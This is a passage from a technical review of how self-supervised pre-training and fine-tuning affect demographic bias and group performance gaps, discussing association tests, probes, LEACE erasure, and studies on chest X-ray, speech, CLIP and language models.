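An association test measures whether a model places pictures of one group closer to a concept than pictures of another group. It is modelled on a psychological test of how quickly people pair words or pictures. Steed and Caliskan (2021) introduced the version for images in *Image representations learned with unsupervised pre-training contain human-like biases*. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) report in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning* that Steed and Caliskan found biased associations in two leading unsupervised models, which could not have learned them from class labels.

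Let X and Y be pictures of men and women, and let A and B be pictures of offices and homes. For each picture t of a person, the test calculates

s(t) = average cosine similarity to A − average cosine similarity to B.

The strength of the association is

d = (average s for X − average s for Y) / standard deviation of s over all the people.

If the average s is 0.10 for men and −0.02 for women, with a standard deviation of 0.10, then d is 1.2. To check whether chance could explain the difference, the researchers shuffle the pictures between X and Y up to 10,000 times and count how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the original.

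Sirotkin and colleagues ran 39 of these tests on 11 self-supervised models with the same architecture and training images. At a significance threshold of 0.01, they detected between 8 and 12 associations in the final layer of the contrastive models, two in a model that learned by clustering images, and none in one that learned to detect image rotation. The difference between contrastive and other models was only just significant (p = 0.049), and one non-contrastive model, trained to predict the relative positions of image patches, had as many associations as the contrastive ones. Several contrastive models also had more associations than a supervised network, so leaving out labels did not reliably reduce them.

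These counts reflect more than what the models learned, because the researchers also detected many associations in an untrained network with random weights. When they scrambled the pixels in the pictures of one pair of concepts and repeated 13 of these tests, 11 associations remained. Pictures of pleasant things, for example, tended to be brighter, as did pictures of people with lighter skin. Such differences between the pictures make any single detection hard to interpret, but they can't explain why the trained models differed, since all of them received the same pictures.

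The researchers also tested whether an association affected later predictions. They trained linear classifiers on two of the models to label relationships between people in photographs. For pictures of professional relationships, the classifier on SimCLR, a contrastive model, was right for 82.5% of those showing only men and 72.7% of those showing only women. With the clustering model, the figures were 74.6% and 81.8%. Sirotkin and colleagues concluded that SimCLR's association of men with careers had carried over to the classifier's predictions. However, the percentages imply that just 22 pictures showed only women, so the difference between the two models' results for women came from two pictures. The clustering model's gap between men and women was nearly as large as SimCLR's, in the opposite direction.

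### A chest X-ray foundation model

Foundation models are large pre-trained models intended for many later tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined one trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays. They balanced the test patients by race, age and disease, then compared the model with a network trained on CheXpert to detect disease.

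One study compared men with women, and three racial groups pairwise, along the three directions in which patients varied most in each model's representation. Of the 12 comparisons for each model, 10 showed a significant difference in the foundation model and 4 in the other network.

The foundation model's predictions also varied more between groups than the CheXpert network's, and were less accurate overall. The researchers trained three classifiers on the frozen foundation model and measured the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. For recognising X-rays with no disease, this score was about 7% lower for women than the average across groups. For detecting fluid around the lungs, it was about 11% lower for Black patients.

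This study is sometimes relevant to self-supervised learning only by analogy, because the foundation model's contrastive training used labels. The training pulled together the representations of X-rays that shared a label, normal or abnormal. Software had extracted these labels from radiologists' reports. Glocker and colleagues expected fully self-supervised models to have similar biases, since these also group people who look alike, but they had no such model to test. The later probes of RAD-DINO support their expectation about the encoding of demographic information, though not necessarily about performance.

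The comparison also cannot establish that the encoded information caused the disparities. The foundation model was trained mostly on X-rays from India, while the other network was trained on the same American collection used for testing. The researchers also could not fine-tune the foundation model, because its owner provided only its outputs, and they noted that this might explain part of the difference.

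### Encoded information and unfair predictions

Askari and Golnari found that how easily a demographic attribute could be identified from the encoders did not match the size of the underdiagnosis gap between groups. They trained small neural networks on the frozen encoders and calculated underdiagnosis, the share of X-rays with disease that a model labels as healthy. Sex was the easiest attribute to identify, but underdiagnosis rates for men and women were nearly equal. Patients under 40 had a much higher rate than the largest age group.

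To test whether the encoded information contributed to this gap, the researchers erased age, race and sex with LEACE, a method that removes what a linear classifier could use to identify an attribute. They then retrained the networks.

| | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC for age, linear probe | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| AUC for sex, linear probe | 0.89 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
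| AUC for sex, neural network | 0.91 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Underdiagnosis gap, under 40 | 16.7 points | 5.4 points | 13.6 points | 10.1 points |
| Underdiagnosis gap, 40 to 60 | 8.6 points | 3.5 points | 6.9 points | 5.1 points |

(The researchers used slightly different probes here from those in the earlier table.)

The age gaps narrowed, while diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01 to 0.02. The result comes from three training runs, and the researchers used the test patients when fitting the erasure, so it is better evidence about causes than about a method hospitals could use. It supports part of the reasoning behind the 2024 claim, since removing group information from a representation can narrow a gap. But the researchers had to remove that information themselves because pre-training had left it in place.

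A classifier may use encoded demographic information for more than one reason. Glaucoma is more common in older people, and both glaucoma and ageing change the optic disc at the back of the eye. If erasing age makes a model worse at detecting glaucoma, the model may have used age as a shortcut, or the erasure may have removed real signs of disease. Sharma (2026) separated these explanations in *Shortcut or Overlap?* by pairing each patient who had the disease with a healthy one of about the same age. Age then no longer predicted the diagnosis, so using it as a shortcut would not help a classifier trained on these pairs.

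Erasing age and sex information from RETFound, a self-supervised model of retinal images, lowered the AUC for glaucoma by 0.057 on one dataset. The drop disappeared after age matching. Sharma tested six models on eye and chest images, also matching on sex where there were enough patients, and found no remaining drop above 0.005, the smallest the test could reliably detect. The classifiers had apparently used age and sex because these predicted the diagnosis in their training data. A classifier built on the same encoder might therefore use age and sex as a shortcut with one set of labels but not with another.

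### The problem with removing all group information

A probe can predict people's groups even when a representation contains only their diagnoses. Suppose 40% of group A and 10% of group B have a disease, and the representation is 1 for everyone who has it and 0 for everyone else. A probe would predict the group with an AUC of 0.65 because the disease is more common in group A. A classifier could still use this representation to predict the disease perfectly, which would satisfy equalized odds.

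Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) show in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* that removing demographic information can make predictions less fair. Hiding the group completely produces demographic parity, but when outcomes differ between groups, the predictions generally cannot also satisfy equalized odds. The researchers trained models on a Dutch dataset after increasing the difference in outcomes between groups.

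| Dutch dataset | AUC for group | Demographic parity gap | Equalized odds gap | AUC for outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.77 | 30 points | 5 points | 0.90 |
| Groups matched overall | 0.52 | 1 point | 31 points | 0.71 |
| Groups matched within each outcome | 0.68 | 27 points | 3 points | 0.89 |

For the last row, the researchers required the groups' representations to match only among people with the same outcome. A probe could still identify a person's group fairly well, but the equalized odds gap was smaller than with ordinary training.

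Parikh and colleagues' results on chest X-rays were more favourable to removing demographic information. After ordinary training, a probe could identify sex with an AUC of 0.98 even among patients with the same diagnosis, so differences in disease rates could not explain why the model encoded sex. Matching the groups overall reduced the AUC for sex to about 0.63 and roughly halved the equalized odds gap, while diagnostic AUC fell by only 0.01. They therefore recommend limiting excess group information instead of trying to eliminate it all.

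Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, found that a language model's bias can also fall while it keeps its ability to recognise demographic groups. They tested recognition by asking Gemma-2-9B, a Google model trained further after pre-training, to match names to races and genders. They then tested for stereotypes by asking it to match professions to races and genders, and measured bias as the distance between its answers and an even split across groups.

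One study used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, to find the features that contributed most to the model's answers about names. Switching off the features for race reduced racial bias about professions by 34.2%, while accuracy in recognising race from names fell by 2.1%. For gender, bias fell by 6.1% and recognition improved slightly. The method was unreliable elsewhere. It increased bias by 75.5% in predictions of the education that jobs require, partly because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for too many professions.

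### Gaps without recoverable group information

Hiding group membership from a classifier does not guarantee equal accuracy either. Suppose half of each group has a high score and half has a low one, so the score can't be used to predict anyone's group. In group A, 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers are ill, while in group B the figures are 70% and 30%. A classifier that predicts illness for high scorers only is wrong about 10% of group A and 30% of group B.

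An audit of software that predicts whether students will answer their next question correctly suggests this can happen in practice. In *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested four neural networks on 15.9 million answers to mathematics questions. All four were less accurate for students eligible for free school meals, a common measure of poverty in the UK, with AUCs about two points lower than for other students.

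The researchers measured the gap with ABROCA, the area between two groups' curves of true-positive against false-positive rates. It is 0 when the curves coincide. Three networks had a gap of 0.018, and the most accurate network, AKT, had a gap of 0.023. Reweighing the training data did not change these gaps. Adversarial debiasing raised the gap by about 0.001 in one network and did not change it in the others, even though the adversary could identify students' groups no better than chance.

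Dang and colleagues inferred that the networks already contained little group information, but the evidence for this is limited. The adversary performed at chance while they were training the networks to defeat it, so the training may have removed the information. They also did not train a new probe on the finished networks, and one might have found more. Either way, making the group harder to recover did not close the gap.

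The networks were supervised from the start, so the audit does not test pre-training. Part of AKT's gap may come from the component that estimates each question's difficulty. When the researchers removed it, the gap fell from 0.023 to 0.018 and the AUC from 0.807 to 0.766, both close to the other networks' values. They suggested that the rest of the gap could come from errors in the labels or differences in how well the data cover each group, but they tested neither explanation.

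### Entanglement in speech models

Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) prove a theorem about how far information about a speaker's voice overlaps with information about the words, not how much voice information there is. The theorem does not seem to contradict these findings, although the paper's title, *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, suggests that it does.

Imagine that a speech representation has one set of directions that record the words and another that record the voice. The paper measures their overlap as

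Λ = (cos² θ₁ + … + cos² θₘ) / m,

where the θs are the angles between the two sets of directions and m is the number of directions in each. Λ is 0 if the sets are perpendicular and 1 if they coincide. For a linear probe that reads the words, disparity is the difference between two groups' average outputs. The theorem states that

average squared disparity ≥ ρ² δ² Λ / m,

where δ is the distance between the groups' average representations and ρ² is the share of the probe that lies in the word directions. With one direction in each set, an angle of 60° gives Λ = 0.25. If the groups are one unit apart and the probe reads only the words, their average outputs differ by 0.5.

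The proof assumes that:

- words, voice and speaking style are uncorrelated and simply add together, along with random noise
- the groups differ only in voice, and say the same things in the same styles
- the difference between the groups points in a random direction within the voice directions
- the probe's direction is random too, both within the word directions and outside them.

The bound is an average over these random directions, so a particular classifier could have a smaller disparity or none. It concerns average outputs, so it is closer to demographic parity than to equal error rates. A second result applies to every sufficiently well-aligned probe, but only if the groups differ along the voice direction that overlaps most with the words.

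Shamsaie and Modarressi tested ten encoders on 28,800 synthetic recordings, combining 120 sentences, 24 voices and 10 speaking styles. They measured how well each encoder separated voices and sentences on a scale from 0 to 1. The accent gap is the difference between the highest and lowest sentence scores across accents.

| | Four speech-recognition encoders | Four self-supervised encoders |
|---|---|---|
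| Voice information | 0.48–0.58 | 0.71–0.84 |
| Sentence information | 0.82–0.87 | 0.41–0.52 |
| Overlap (Λ) | 0.46–0.56 | 0.29–0.33 |
| Accent gap | 0.071–0.091 | 0.041–0.055 |
| Gender gap in recognising style | 0.027–0.035 | 0.036–0.052 |

The self-supervised encoders contained more information about voices than the speech-recognition encoders but had smaller accent gaps, which again shows that more group information need not mean a larger gap. The smaller gaps are only weak evidence that the self-supervised encoders were fairer, because they were also much worse at separating sentences. As a share of the sentence-separation score, their accent gaps averaged about 11%, compared with 10% for the speech-recognition encoders. The self-supervised encoders also had larger gender gaps.

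The researchers then added a small network, ORCA, that separates voice, words and style. They trained it with a penalty for overlap and with batches balanced across voices. On one self-supervised encoder, the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.08 and the accent gap from 0.041 to 0.019, while voice information rose slightly. As in the language-model study, bias fell without losing group information. However, all the synthetic recordings came from one speech generator, so some differences between accents may reflect how it imitates them.

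### What a probe can establish

The 2024 claim is that pre-training resembles a pre-processing method that removes "discriminatory signals". A successful probe is good evidence against complete removal. If a linear classifier can predict sex from a frozen representation with an AUC of 0.98, a later predictor can too, so the representation lacks the guarantee of near-parity it would have if it hid the group.

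Partial removal is harder to assess because it requires a comparison. An encoder cannot add information about a person's sex that was missing from the input, but it can make that information easier or harder to extract. An AUC of 0.70 would suggest some removal if the same probe scored 0.90 on the original records, but if it scored 0.60 on them, it would suggest that the encoder had made sex easier to predict. Askari and Golnari compared encoders with one another, not with the original images or a supervised counterpart. Yfantidou and colleagues did compare pre-trained and supervised networks, but they measured the distances between groups, which were larger in the pre-trained network.

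A probe that fails to predict the group is weaker evidence than one that succeeds, because a more complex probe or a larger sample might still reveal the group. Testing several kinds of probe reduces the risk of missing group information. Testing them on people with the same outcome separates group information the model holds beyond the outcome from information that only reflects how common the outcome is in each group.

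A probe can detect demographic information in a pre-trained model, but it can't show whether a later classifier will use that information. Testing this requires an intervention, such as erasing the information and retraining the classifier, and then measuring the gap between groups. Pre-training could still narrow gaps while keeping group information, for example by separating signs of race from signs of illness, but that would be a different mechanism from the one claimed.

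## What fine-tuning does to group gaps

Pre-trained encoders often keep information about people's sex, race and age, so group gaps depend partly on how the classifier uses that information. The classifier learns how to use it during fine-tuning, which Yfantidou and colleagues compared to an in-processing fairness method because of its regularising effect.

### Fine-tuning as a constrained problem

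Let w stand for a model's weights and w⁰ for their values after pre-training. Fine-tuning with some layers frozen solves this problem:

minimise task loss(w), subject to w = w⁰ in the frozen layers.

The task loss measures the model's errors on the labelled examples.

A softer version lets all the weights change but adds a cost for moving them:

minimise task loss(w) + μ × ‖w − w⁰‖²,

where ‖w − w⁰‖² is the sum of the squared changes and μ sets the cost. Stopping training early has a similar effect, because the weights have less time to move.

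The gap penalty described earlier has almost the same form, with λ × group gap(w) as the second term.

With both the fine-tuning term and the fairness term, the developer gives up some fit to the labels for something else, which is the best argument for comparing them. But the fine-tuning term measures how far the weights have moved, while the fairness term measures how differently the model treats groups. The gap between groups can grow a lot after a small change in the weights or close after a large one.

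### The label-shuffling test

A simple test separates the two objectives. It randomly shuffles people's group labels, leaves their records and outcomes unchanged, and recalculates each objective for the same model. If the model uses group membership as an input, the test shuffles only the copy in the objective.

The lender's model from earlier has an error rate of 16% and a 20-point gap in true-positive rates. With the error rate as the task loss and λ = 0.2, the penalised objective is 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.20. Across both groups, the model approves 44 of the 60 people who repaid, or 73%. In a much larger dataset with the same proportions, shuffling the group labels would give both groups a rate of about 73%, so the gap would almost vanish and the penalised objective would fall to about 0.16. The fine-tuning objective is the same before and after shuffling for any weights, so fine-tuning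 with the same random seed would produce exactly the same model.

The label-shuffling test can miss some explicit fairness methods. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020) used two such methods, and the test identifies only one. Adversarial debiasing needs a label for the dialect or gender associated with each text, so shuffling those labels changes the objective. Explanation regularisation penalises a hate-speech classifier for relying on listed words such as "muslim" and "black". The researchers chose these words to protect particular groups, and ordinary fine-tuning has no such list, but the method needs no group label for each text, so shuffling has no effect.

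An objective that ignores groups can still produce a model with smaller gaps. The test shows only that training does not aim for them.

### How regularisation affects small groups

Ordinary regularisation can help small groups by limiting overfitting. When a group has few examples, a flexible network can memorise them, including their quirks and errors, and then do badly on new people from that group. Keeping the weights near their pre-trained values makes memorisation harder, but it helps only if those values suit the group.

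An invented example shows both effects. Suppose a model has one weight per group, which should equal the group's average on some measurement. Individual values vary around that average with a variance of 1. If the task loss is the total squared error, the penalty on movement gives a fitted weight of

(n × sample average + μ × starting value) / (n + μ),

where n is the number of examples from the group. With μ = 10, a group with 1,000 examples ends up 1% of the way from its sample average to the starting value, and a group with 10 examples ends up halfway.

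| Expected squared error in the weight | No penalty | Penalty, starting value correct | Penalty, starting value wrong by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group with 1,000 examples | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Group with 10 examples | 0.100 | 0.025 | 0.275 |

The same penalty cuts the small group's error by three quarters or nearly triples it, depending on how far off the starting value is. It increases the error once the starting value is off by more than about 0.55. If the unlabelled data came mostly from the larger group, the starting value for the smaller group could easily be further off than that. Real networks share weights between groups, so the effects are harder to predict, but the risk is similar.

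Jin and colleagues tested both kinds of constraint on language models. They took encoders they had already made less biased on one dataset and fine-tuned them on another without any fairness method. Limiting changes to the encoder should have helped preserve the earlier reduction in bias. They measured how often each classifier correctly left harmless text unflagged. The text was either news sentences that mention groups such as Muslims or posts in African American Vernacular English, which toxicity classifiers tend to flag too often.

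| Harmless text correctly left alone | Ordinary fine-tuning | Penalty on weight changes | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences, classifier fine-tuned on posts from Gab | 75.3% | 71.9% | 84.5% |
| News sentences, classifier fine-tuned on posts from Stormfront | 81.2% | 80.4% | 64.6% |
| Posts in African American Vernacular English | 81.2% | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Freezing the encoder helped in one case and made the results much worse in the other two. With a frozen encoder, the classifier wrongly flagged 35% of the posts in African American Vernacular English, up from 19%. The penalty on weight changes made little difference and never helped on this measure. Jin and colleagues suggest that a frozen encoder is less able to represent the new task, so the classifier relies on simple but misleading patterns.

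An experiment with photographs also found that a tight constraint could hurt. Ramapuram, Busbridge and Webb (2021), in *Evaluating the fairness of fine-tuning strategies in self-supervised learning*, pre-trained a contrastive encoder on 162,770 pictures of celebrities, without labels. They then trained a classifier to recognise 40 attributes, such as whether someone is bald or wears a necktie, and allowed different parts of the encoder to change. For each attribute, they compared people who had it with people who didn't, and recorded the lower of the two groups' F1 scores. (F1 combines the share of positive cases that a model finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right.)

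| What could change in the encoder | Lower F1, median over all attributes | Lower F1, men or others | Lower F1, bald people or others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| Batch-normalisation statistics | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| Everything | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Everything, with no pre-training | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal signals using running averages of their mean and spread. Updating only these averages produced about 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. When the weights are frozen, the averages depend on the images but not their labels, so the frozen model's main problem was probably out-of-date averages rather than a lack of labelled training.

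These gains were mostly in accuracy. The median F1 gap between groups stayed at 0.03 to 0.04, so both groups improved by similar amounts. That is better than narrowing the gap by making results worse for the better-served group, but it is weak evidence that fine-tuning equalises treatment. Small groups sometimes gained more. For example, only 2% of the pictures showed bald people, and the F1 gap between them and others fell from 0.19 with a frozen encoder to 0.10 with full fine-tuning. Most of the 40 attributes are not protected ones. The fully fine-tuned model was also only slightly better than the one trained without pre-training.

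### Fine-tuning a fair model

If fine-tuning worked like an in-processing method, it should at least keep a fair model fair. Zhang and Zhou (2024), in *Bias Mitigation in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Models for Enhanced Fairness and Efficiency*, tested this on a small network that used US census records to predict whether people earned over $50,000 a year. They first trained it on 60% of the data with an explicit penalty for gaps between men and women, then fine-tuned only its last layer on new data without the penalty.

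| Gap that the first stage penalised | Penalty strength | Gap before fine-tuning | Gap after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalized odds | 0.1 | 0.068 | 0.206 |
| Equalized odds | 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.183 |
| Equalized odds | 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.186 |
| Demographic parity | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.171 |
| Demographic parity | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.173 |
| Demographic parity | 0.9 | 0.031 | 0.172 |

(The equalized odds gap here is the sum of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.)

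After fine-tuning, the demographic parity gap was about 0.17 however fair the model had been at the start. A model trained without any fairness penalty had a gap of 0.192 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning removed most of the penalty's benefit. In the model with the strongest demographic parity penalty, fine-tuning also reduced the prediction error from 20.2% to 17.1%. The last layer probably went back to using signals linked to gender because they helped it match the recorded incomes.

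Even freezing the encoder, which tightly constrains fine-tuning, did not protect the model's fairness. The experiment provides little evidence about self-supervised pre-training, because its first stage used labels and it covered only one dataset. It does test whether fine-tuning works like an in-processing fairness method, and fine-tuning widened the group gaps that such methods are meant to narrow.

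### The make-up of the fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning can also remove bias that a model learned earlier, if the new data counteract that bias. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) pre-trained an image model to classify people as men or women, which made it likely to carry gender bias. For comparison, they pre-trained three control models to recognise hats, fringes or chubbiness. They fine-tuned every layer of each model on 1,024 pictures to recognise 11 other attributes, then measured the difference in false-positive rates between women and men.

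After fine-tuning, the gender-trained model was more biased than the most biased control on four of the eleven attributes, including earrings and bags under the eyes. The earlier bias was more likely to persist when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the fine-tuning data, when it was harder to see than gender, and when there were few pictures. For earrings, the two kinds of model reached similar gaps after about 512 pictures, but for bags under the eyes this took about 4,096. A network with no pre-training had smaller gaps than either until the researchers used the full set of about 130,000 pictures, although it was less accurate.

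The researchers then changed the share of women among people with bags under their eyes in the fine-tuning data. In the test pictures, that share was 20%. When the fine-tuning data had the same share, a contrastive model called MoCo wrongly labeled men as having bags under their eyes far more often than it did women.

| Women among people with eye bags in the fine-tuning data | AUC | Excess false-positive rate for men |
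|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 46 points |
| 30% | 0.88 | 27 points |
| 40% | 0.85 | 5 points |

Reweighting the existing pictures also helped, but less. Raising the weighted share of women to 40% reduced the excess from 45 points to 17, and AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.86.

The approach also worked for underrepresentation. The researchers fine-tuned a model on 128 pictures of household objects, 10% of them from a collection that covers homes at many income levels around the world. The model recognised 8.4% of the objects in that collection. When they raised the collection's share to 20%, the model recognised 21.7%. A model with more geographically diverse pre-training, fine-tuned on the original 10% mix, recognised 13.1%.

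These results show that fine-tuning data can outweigh pre-training, but the improvement came from deliberately choosing or reweighting pictures by gender, which is an explicit pre-processing method applied to the fine-tuning set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the unaltered mix gave the 46-point gap.

Freezing layers could limit this kind of correction. In an earlier study by Salman and colleagues, bias from pre-training sometimes persisted even though the fine-tuning data did not contain it. Wang and Russakovsky think frozen layers probably explain why that study's results differ from theirs. They also cite work in which retraining only the last layer reduced reliance on misleading correlations, but that work used the full set of celebrity pictures. A frozen encoder therefore does not always preserve bias, but it makes it harder for a small balanced dataset to remove it.

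### Whether earlier debiasing lasts

If developers could remove bias once, before anyone fine-tunes the model, they wouldn't have to depend on the fine-tuning data. Two studies of RoBERTa, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, reached different conclusions about whether this works.

In their simplest experiment, Jin and colleagues split a set of posts from the social network Gab in half. They trained a hate-speech classifier on the first half with explanation regularisation, then replaced its classification head and fine-tuned the classifier on the second half in the ordinary way. To measure bias, they added up the differences between the false-positive rate for sentences mentioning each group and the overall rate.

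| Training | Differences in false-positive rates, added up |
|---|---|
| Second half only, no fairness method | 21.5 |
| Both halves, no fairness method | 17.7 |
| Both halves, fairness method on the first | 10.0 |
| Second half only, with fairness method | 4.8 |

Much of the benefit survived fine-tuning, but using the fairness method in the final stage worked better. The researchers suggest that the benefit survived because the first stage had reduced both the classifier's reliance on group names and the gradient of that reliance, which indicates how quickly further training will change it. This would have made fine-tuning less likely to restore the reliance.

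Debiasing the first training stage helped less when the two stages used different datasets, and it did not always make up for the bias that stage had added. In one experiment, the model learned to predict people's occupations and then to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The gap between its scores on stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences was 10.5 points after an ordinary first stage, 9.3 after a debiased one, and 8.0 with no first stage.

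Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, found much less carry-over. They removed directions associated with bias from RoBERTa's word representations, then fine-tuned the model to identify people's occupations from online biographies. The treatment reduced the association between pronouns and jobs before fine-tuning but hardly changed the finished classifier. However strongly they applied it, the classifier was still about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography used "he" as one whose biography used "she".

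The same network trained from random starting weights was less accurate (80.4% compared with 86.3%), but its gaps across occupations correlated strongly with those of the pre-trained model (0.93). Pre-training had neither caused most of the disparity nor removed it. In a regression, the share of biographies in each occupation that used "she" explained far more of the disparity than the bias measured before fine-tuning.

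When the researchers balanced the pronouns within each occupation, however, the pre-trained model's gaps stayed almost the same. This differs from Wang and Russakovsky's results with images. Steed and colleagues point out that balancing the pronouns leaves the rest of each biography unchanged, so other words can still act as proxies for gender.

In a second task, detecting toxic comments, pre-training made bias harder to remove. The researchers deleted every comment that mentioned groups such as gay people from the fine-tuning data. This removed the original pattern of bias in a network without pre-training, but not in RoBERTa, the pre-trained one. They suspect that RoBERTa had learned from web text to associate words such as "gay" with insults. If so, pre-training introduced bias even without labels, because the unlabelled text contained it.

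The two studies conflict less than they appear to because they tested different interventions. Jin and colleagues trained the whole encoder with a fairness objective on a labelled task, often one close to the final task. Steed and colleagues altered word representations without reference to any task. The second approach is closer to the pre-processing that Yfantidou and colleagues have in mind, and it had much less effect on the final gaps.

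### Bias transfer in CLIP

In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) examined this question in models that work with both images and text. They chose ten versions of CLIP, a model that learns by matching pictures with captions. The versions had similar accuracy but different levels of bias. The researchers connected each one to the same language model, froze both, and trained only a small network between them to answer questions about pictures and write captions.

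In one study, none of the 28 correlations between bias before and after fine-tuning was statistically significant. The correlations covered different measures, tasks and protected attributes, and the strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06). When a version of CLIP worked better for lighter-skinned people, the model fine-tuned from it did not reliably show the same gap.

Ramos and colleagues think the finished models had similar biases because they all had to fit the same language model. The average similarity between the ten models' representations rose from 0.940 to 0.994 after training, but the researchers did not vary the language model to test whether it was the cause. With only ten models, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 or higher to reach significance, so they could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Their results are stronger evidence that the pre-trained model alone does not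 predict the final gap than that pre-training has no effect on it.

### Fine-tuning compared with prompting

A developer can also use a pre-trained model without changing its weights, by putting instructions and a few examples in the prompt. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* (Chen, Alfred and Cohen, 2025) compared this with fine-tuning. The task was to find sentences in hospital notes that cast patients in a negative light, for example by calling them "noncompliant".

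The study compared five small language encoders, including RoBERTa, fine-tuned on 3,543 labelled sentences, with five larger general-purpose models prompted with 0, 4, 8 or 16 examples of each class. For every model, it recorded the largest difference in error rates between groups of patients. The table shows the averages across models. For prompting, it gives the highest average from the four settings.

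| Largest gap between groups | Fine-tuned models | Prompted models |
|---|---|---|
| True-positive rate, by sex | 0.037 | 0.007 |
| True-positive rate, by age | 0.077 | 0.010 |
| True-positive rate, by race | 0.046 | 0.013 |
| False-positive rate, by sex | 0.026 | 0.008 |
| False-positive rate, by age | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| False-positive rate, by race | 0.031 | 0.013 |

The fine-tuned models had larger gaps than the prompted models on every measure. RoBERTa, the most accurate fine-tuned model, had an F1 score of 0.931, compared with 0.901 for the best prompted model, but it also had the largest age gap in true-positive rates, at 0.108. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning improves overall performance by favouring groups with more examples.

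The comparison cannot isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the researchers did not test the same model with both prompting and fine-tuning. The prompted models were larger and were trained on different data, and most had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions.

The prompted models' racial gaps are also surprisingly small. The whole dataset contains only 69 stigmatising sentences about Asian patients. If a model finds 87% of them, the standard error for that group is about four points, so chance should often produce gaps of several points. Yet the largest racial gap in true-positive rates was at most 1.5 points in all 20 combinations of model and setting. Gaps this small are hard to interpret without a replication.

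### What survives of the in-processing analogy

Apart from timing, fine-tuning loosely resembles in-processing because both can limit how closely a model fits its labels. However, fine-tuning does not target the gap between groups. This difference matters in practice because a developer can adjust an in-processing penalty that targets the gap.

Zhang and Zhou's study includes a direct example. Starting from a model with no fairness penalty, they added one while fine-tuning the last layer.

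| Penalty strength during fine-tuning | Equalized odds gap, with equalized odds penalty | Demographic parity gap, with demographic parity penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.223 | 0.192 |
| 0.1 | 0.214 | 0.174 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.168 |
| 0.9 | 0.147 | 0.143 |

Each increase in the penalty narrowed the average gap it targeted, although some of the reductions were small compared with the variation between runs. The strongest penalties also raised the prediction error by more than two points. Zhang and Zhou were still fine-tuning a pre-trained model, but the penalty made the fine-tuning an in-processing method.

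Freezing layers does not let a developer control the gap between groups. It helped in one of Jin and colleagues' experiments and hurt in two, and in the 2024 health study the gaps shrank and then grew as the researchers unfroze more layers. Regularisation may still benefit a small group when the pre-trained weights suit that group, but the developer would have to measure the gap to find out.

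## Group gaps with and without pre-training

Pre-training and ordinary fine-tuning do not target group gaps, but models built this way could still have smaller gaps than models that learn from labels alone. Researchers have compared the two kinds of model on X-rays, photographs, retinal images and speech, without adding a fairness method to either. The pre-trained models have smaller gaps in some comparisons and larger gaps in others, sometimes within the same study.

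### CheXzero and radiologists

Yang, Liu and colleagues studied CheXzero, a chest X-ray model, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025). CheXzero started from CLIP's weights and learned to match X-rays from a Boston hospital with radiologists' reports on them. The researchers used it without fine-tuning. To look for pneumonia, the model compares an X-ray's representation with those of two sentences, "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia".

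They tested the model on five collections of X-rays. (MIMIC here means X-rays from the same hospital as the intensive-care records in the 2024 study.)

| Dataset | Location | X-rays | Attributes recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC | Boston, US | 357,167 | Sex, age, race |
| CheXpert | Stanford, US | 223,458 | Sex, age, race |
| NIH | Bethesda, US | 112,120 | Sex, age |
| PadChest | Alicante, Spain | 160,736 | Sex, age |
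| VinDr | Hanoi, Vietnam | 5,323 | Sex, age |

On 666 X-rays from CheXpert, CheXzero was about as accurate as three radiologists or better, with AUCs of 0.92 to 0.94 for three conditions. But its gaps in underdiagnosis (missed illness) between patient groups were larger than theirs. The test set is small for measuring these gaps. If its patient mix matches that of CheXpert as a whole, it includes about 36 X-rays of Black patients, about 15 of them of women. The reported p-values, one as low as 10⁻²⁰⁶, probably come from comparing 1,000 random resamples of the same X-rays, which would greatly overstate the certainty.

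CheXzero also showed gaps on larger datasets. On MIMIC, it more often missed illness in women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40. Among women, the rate of missed illness differed by about 20 percentage points between those aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Groups with more missed illness had fewer false alarms. This would happen if the model rated these groups' X-rays as healthier overall and the researchers applied the same cut-off to everyone.

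On PadChest, the age gap in underdiagnosis exceeded 20 points for 45 of 48 findings, and the sex gap exceeded 5 points for 31. The largest gaps come from rare findings. The age gap was 100 points for tracheostomy tubes, but only 163 X-rays showed such a tube.

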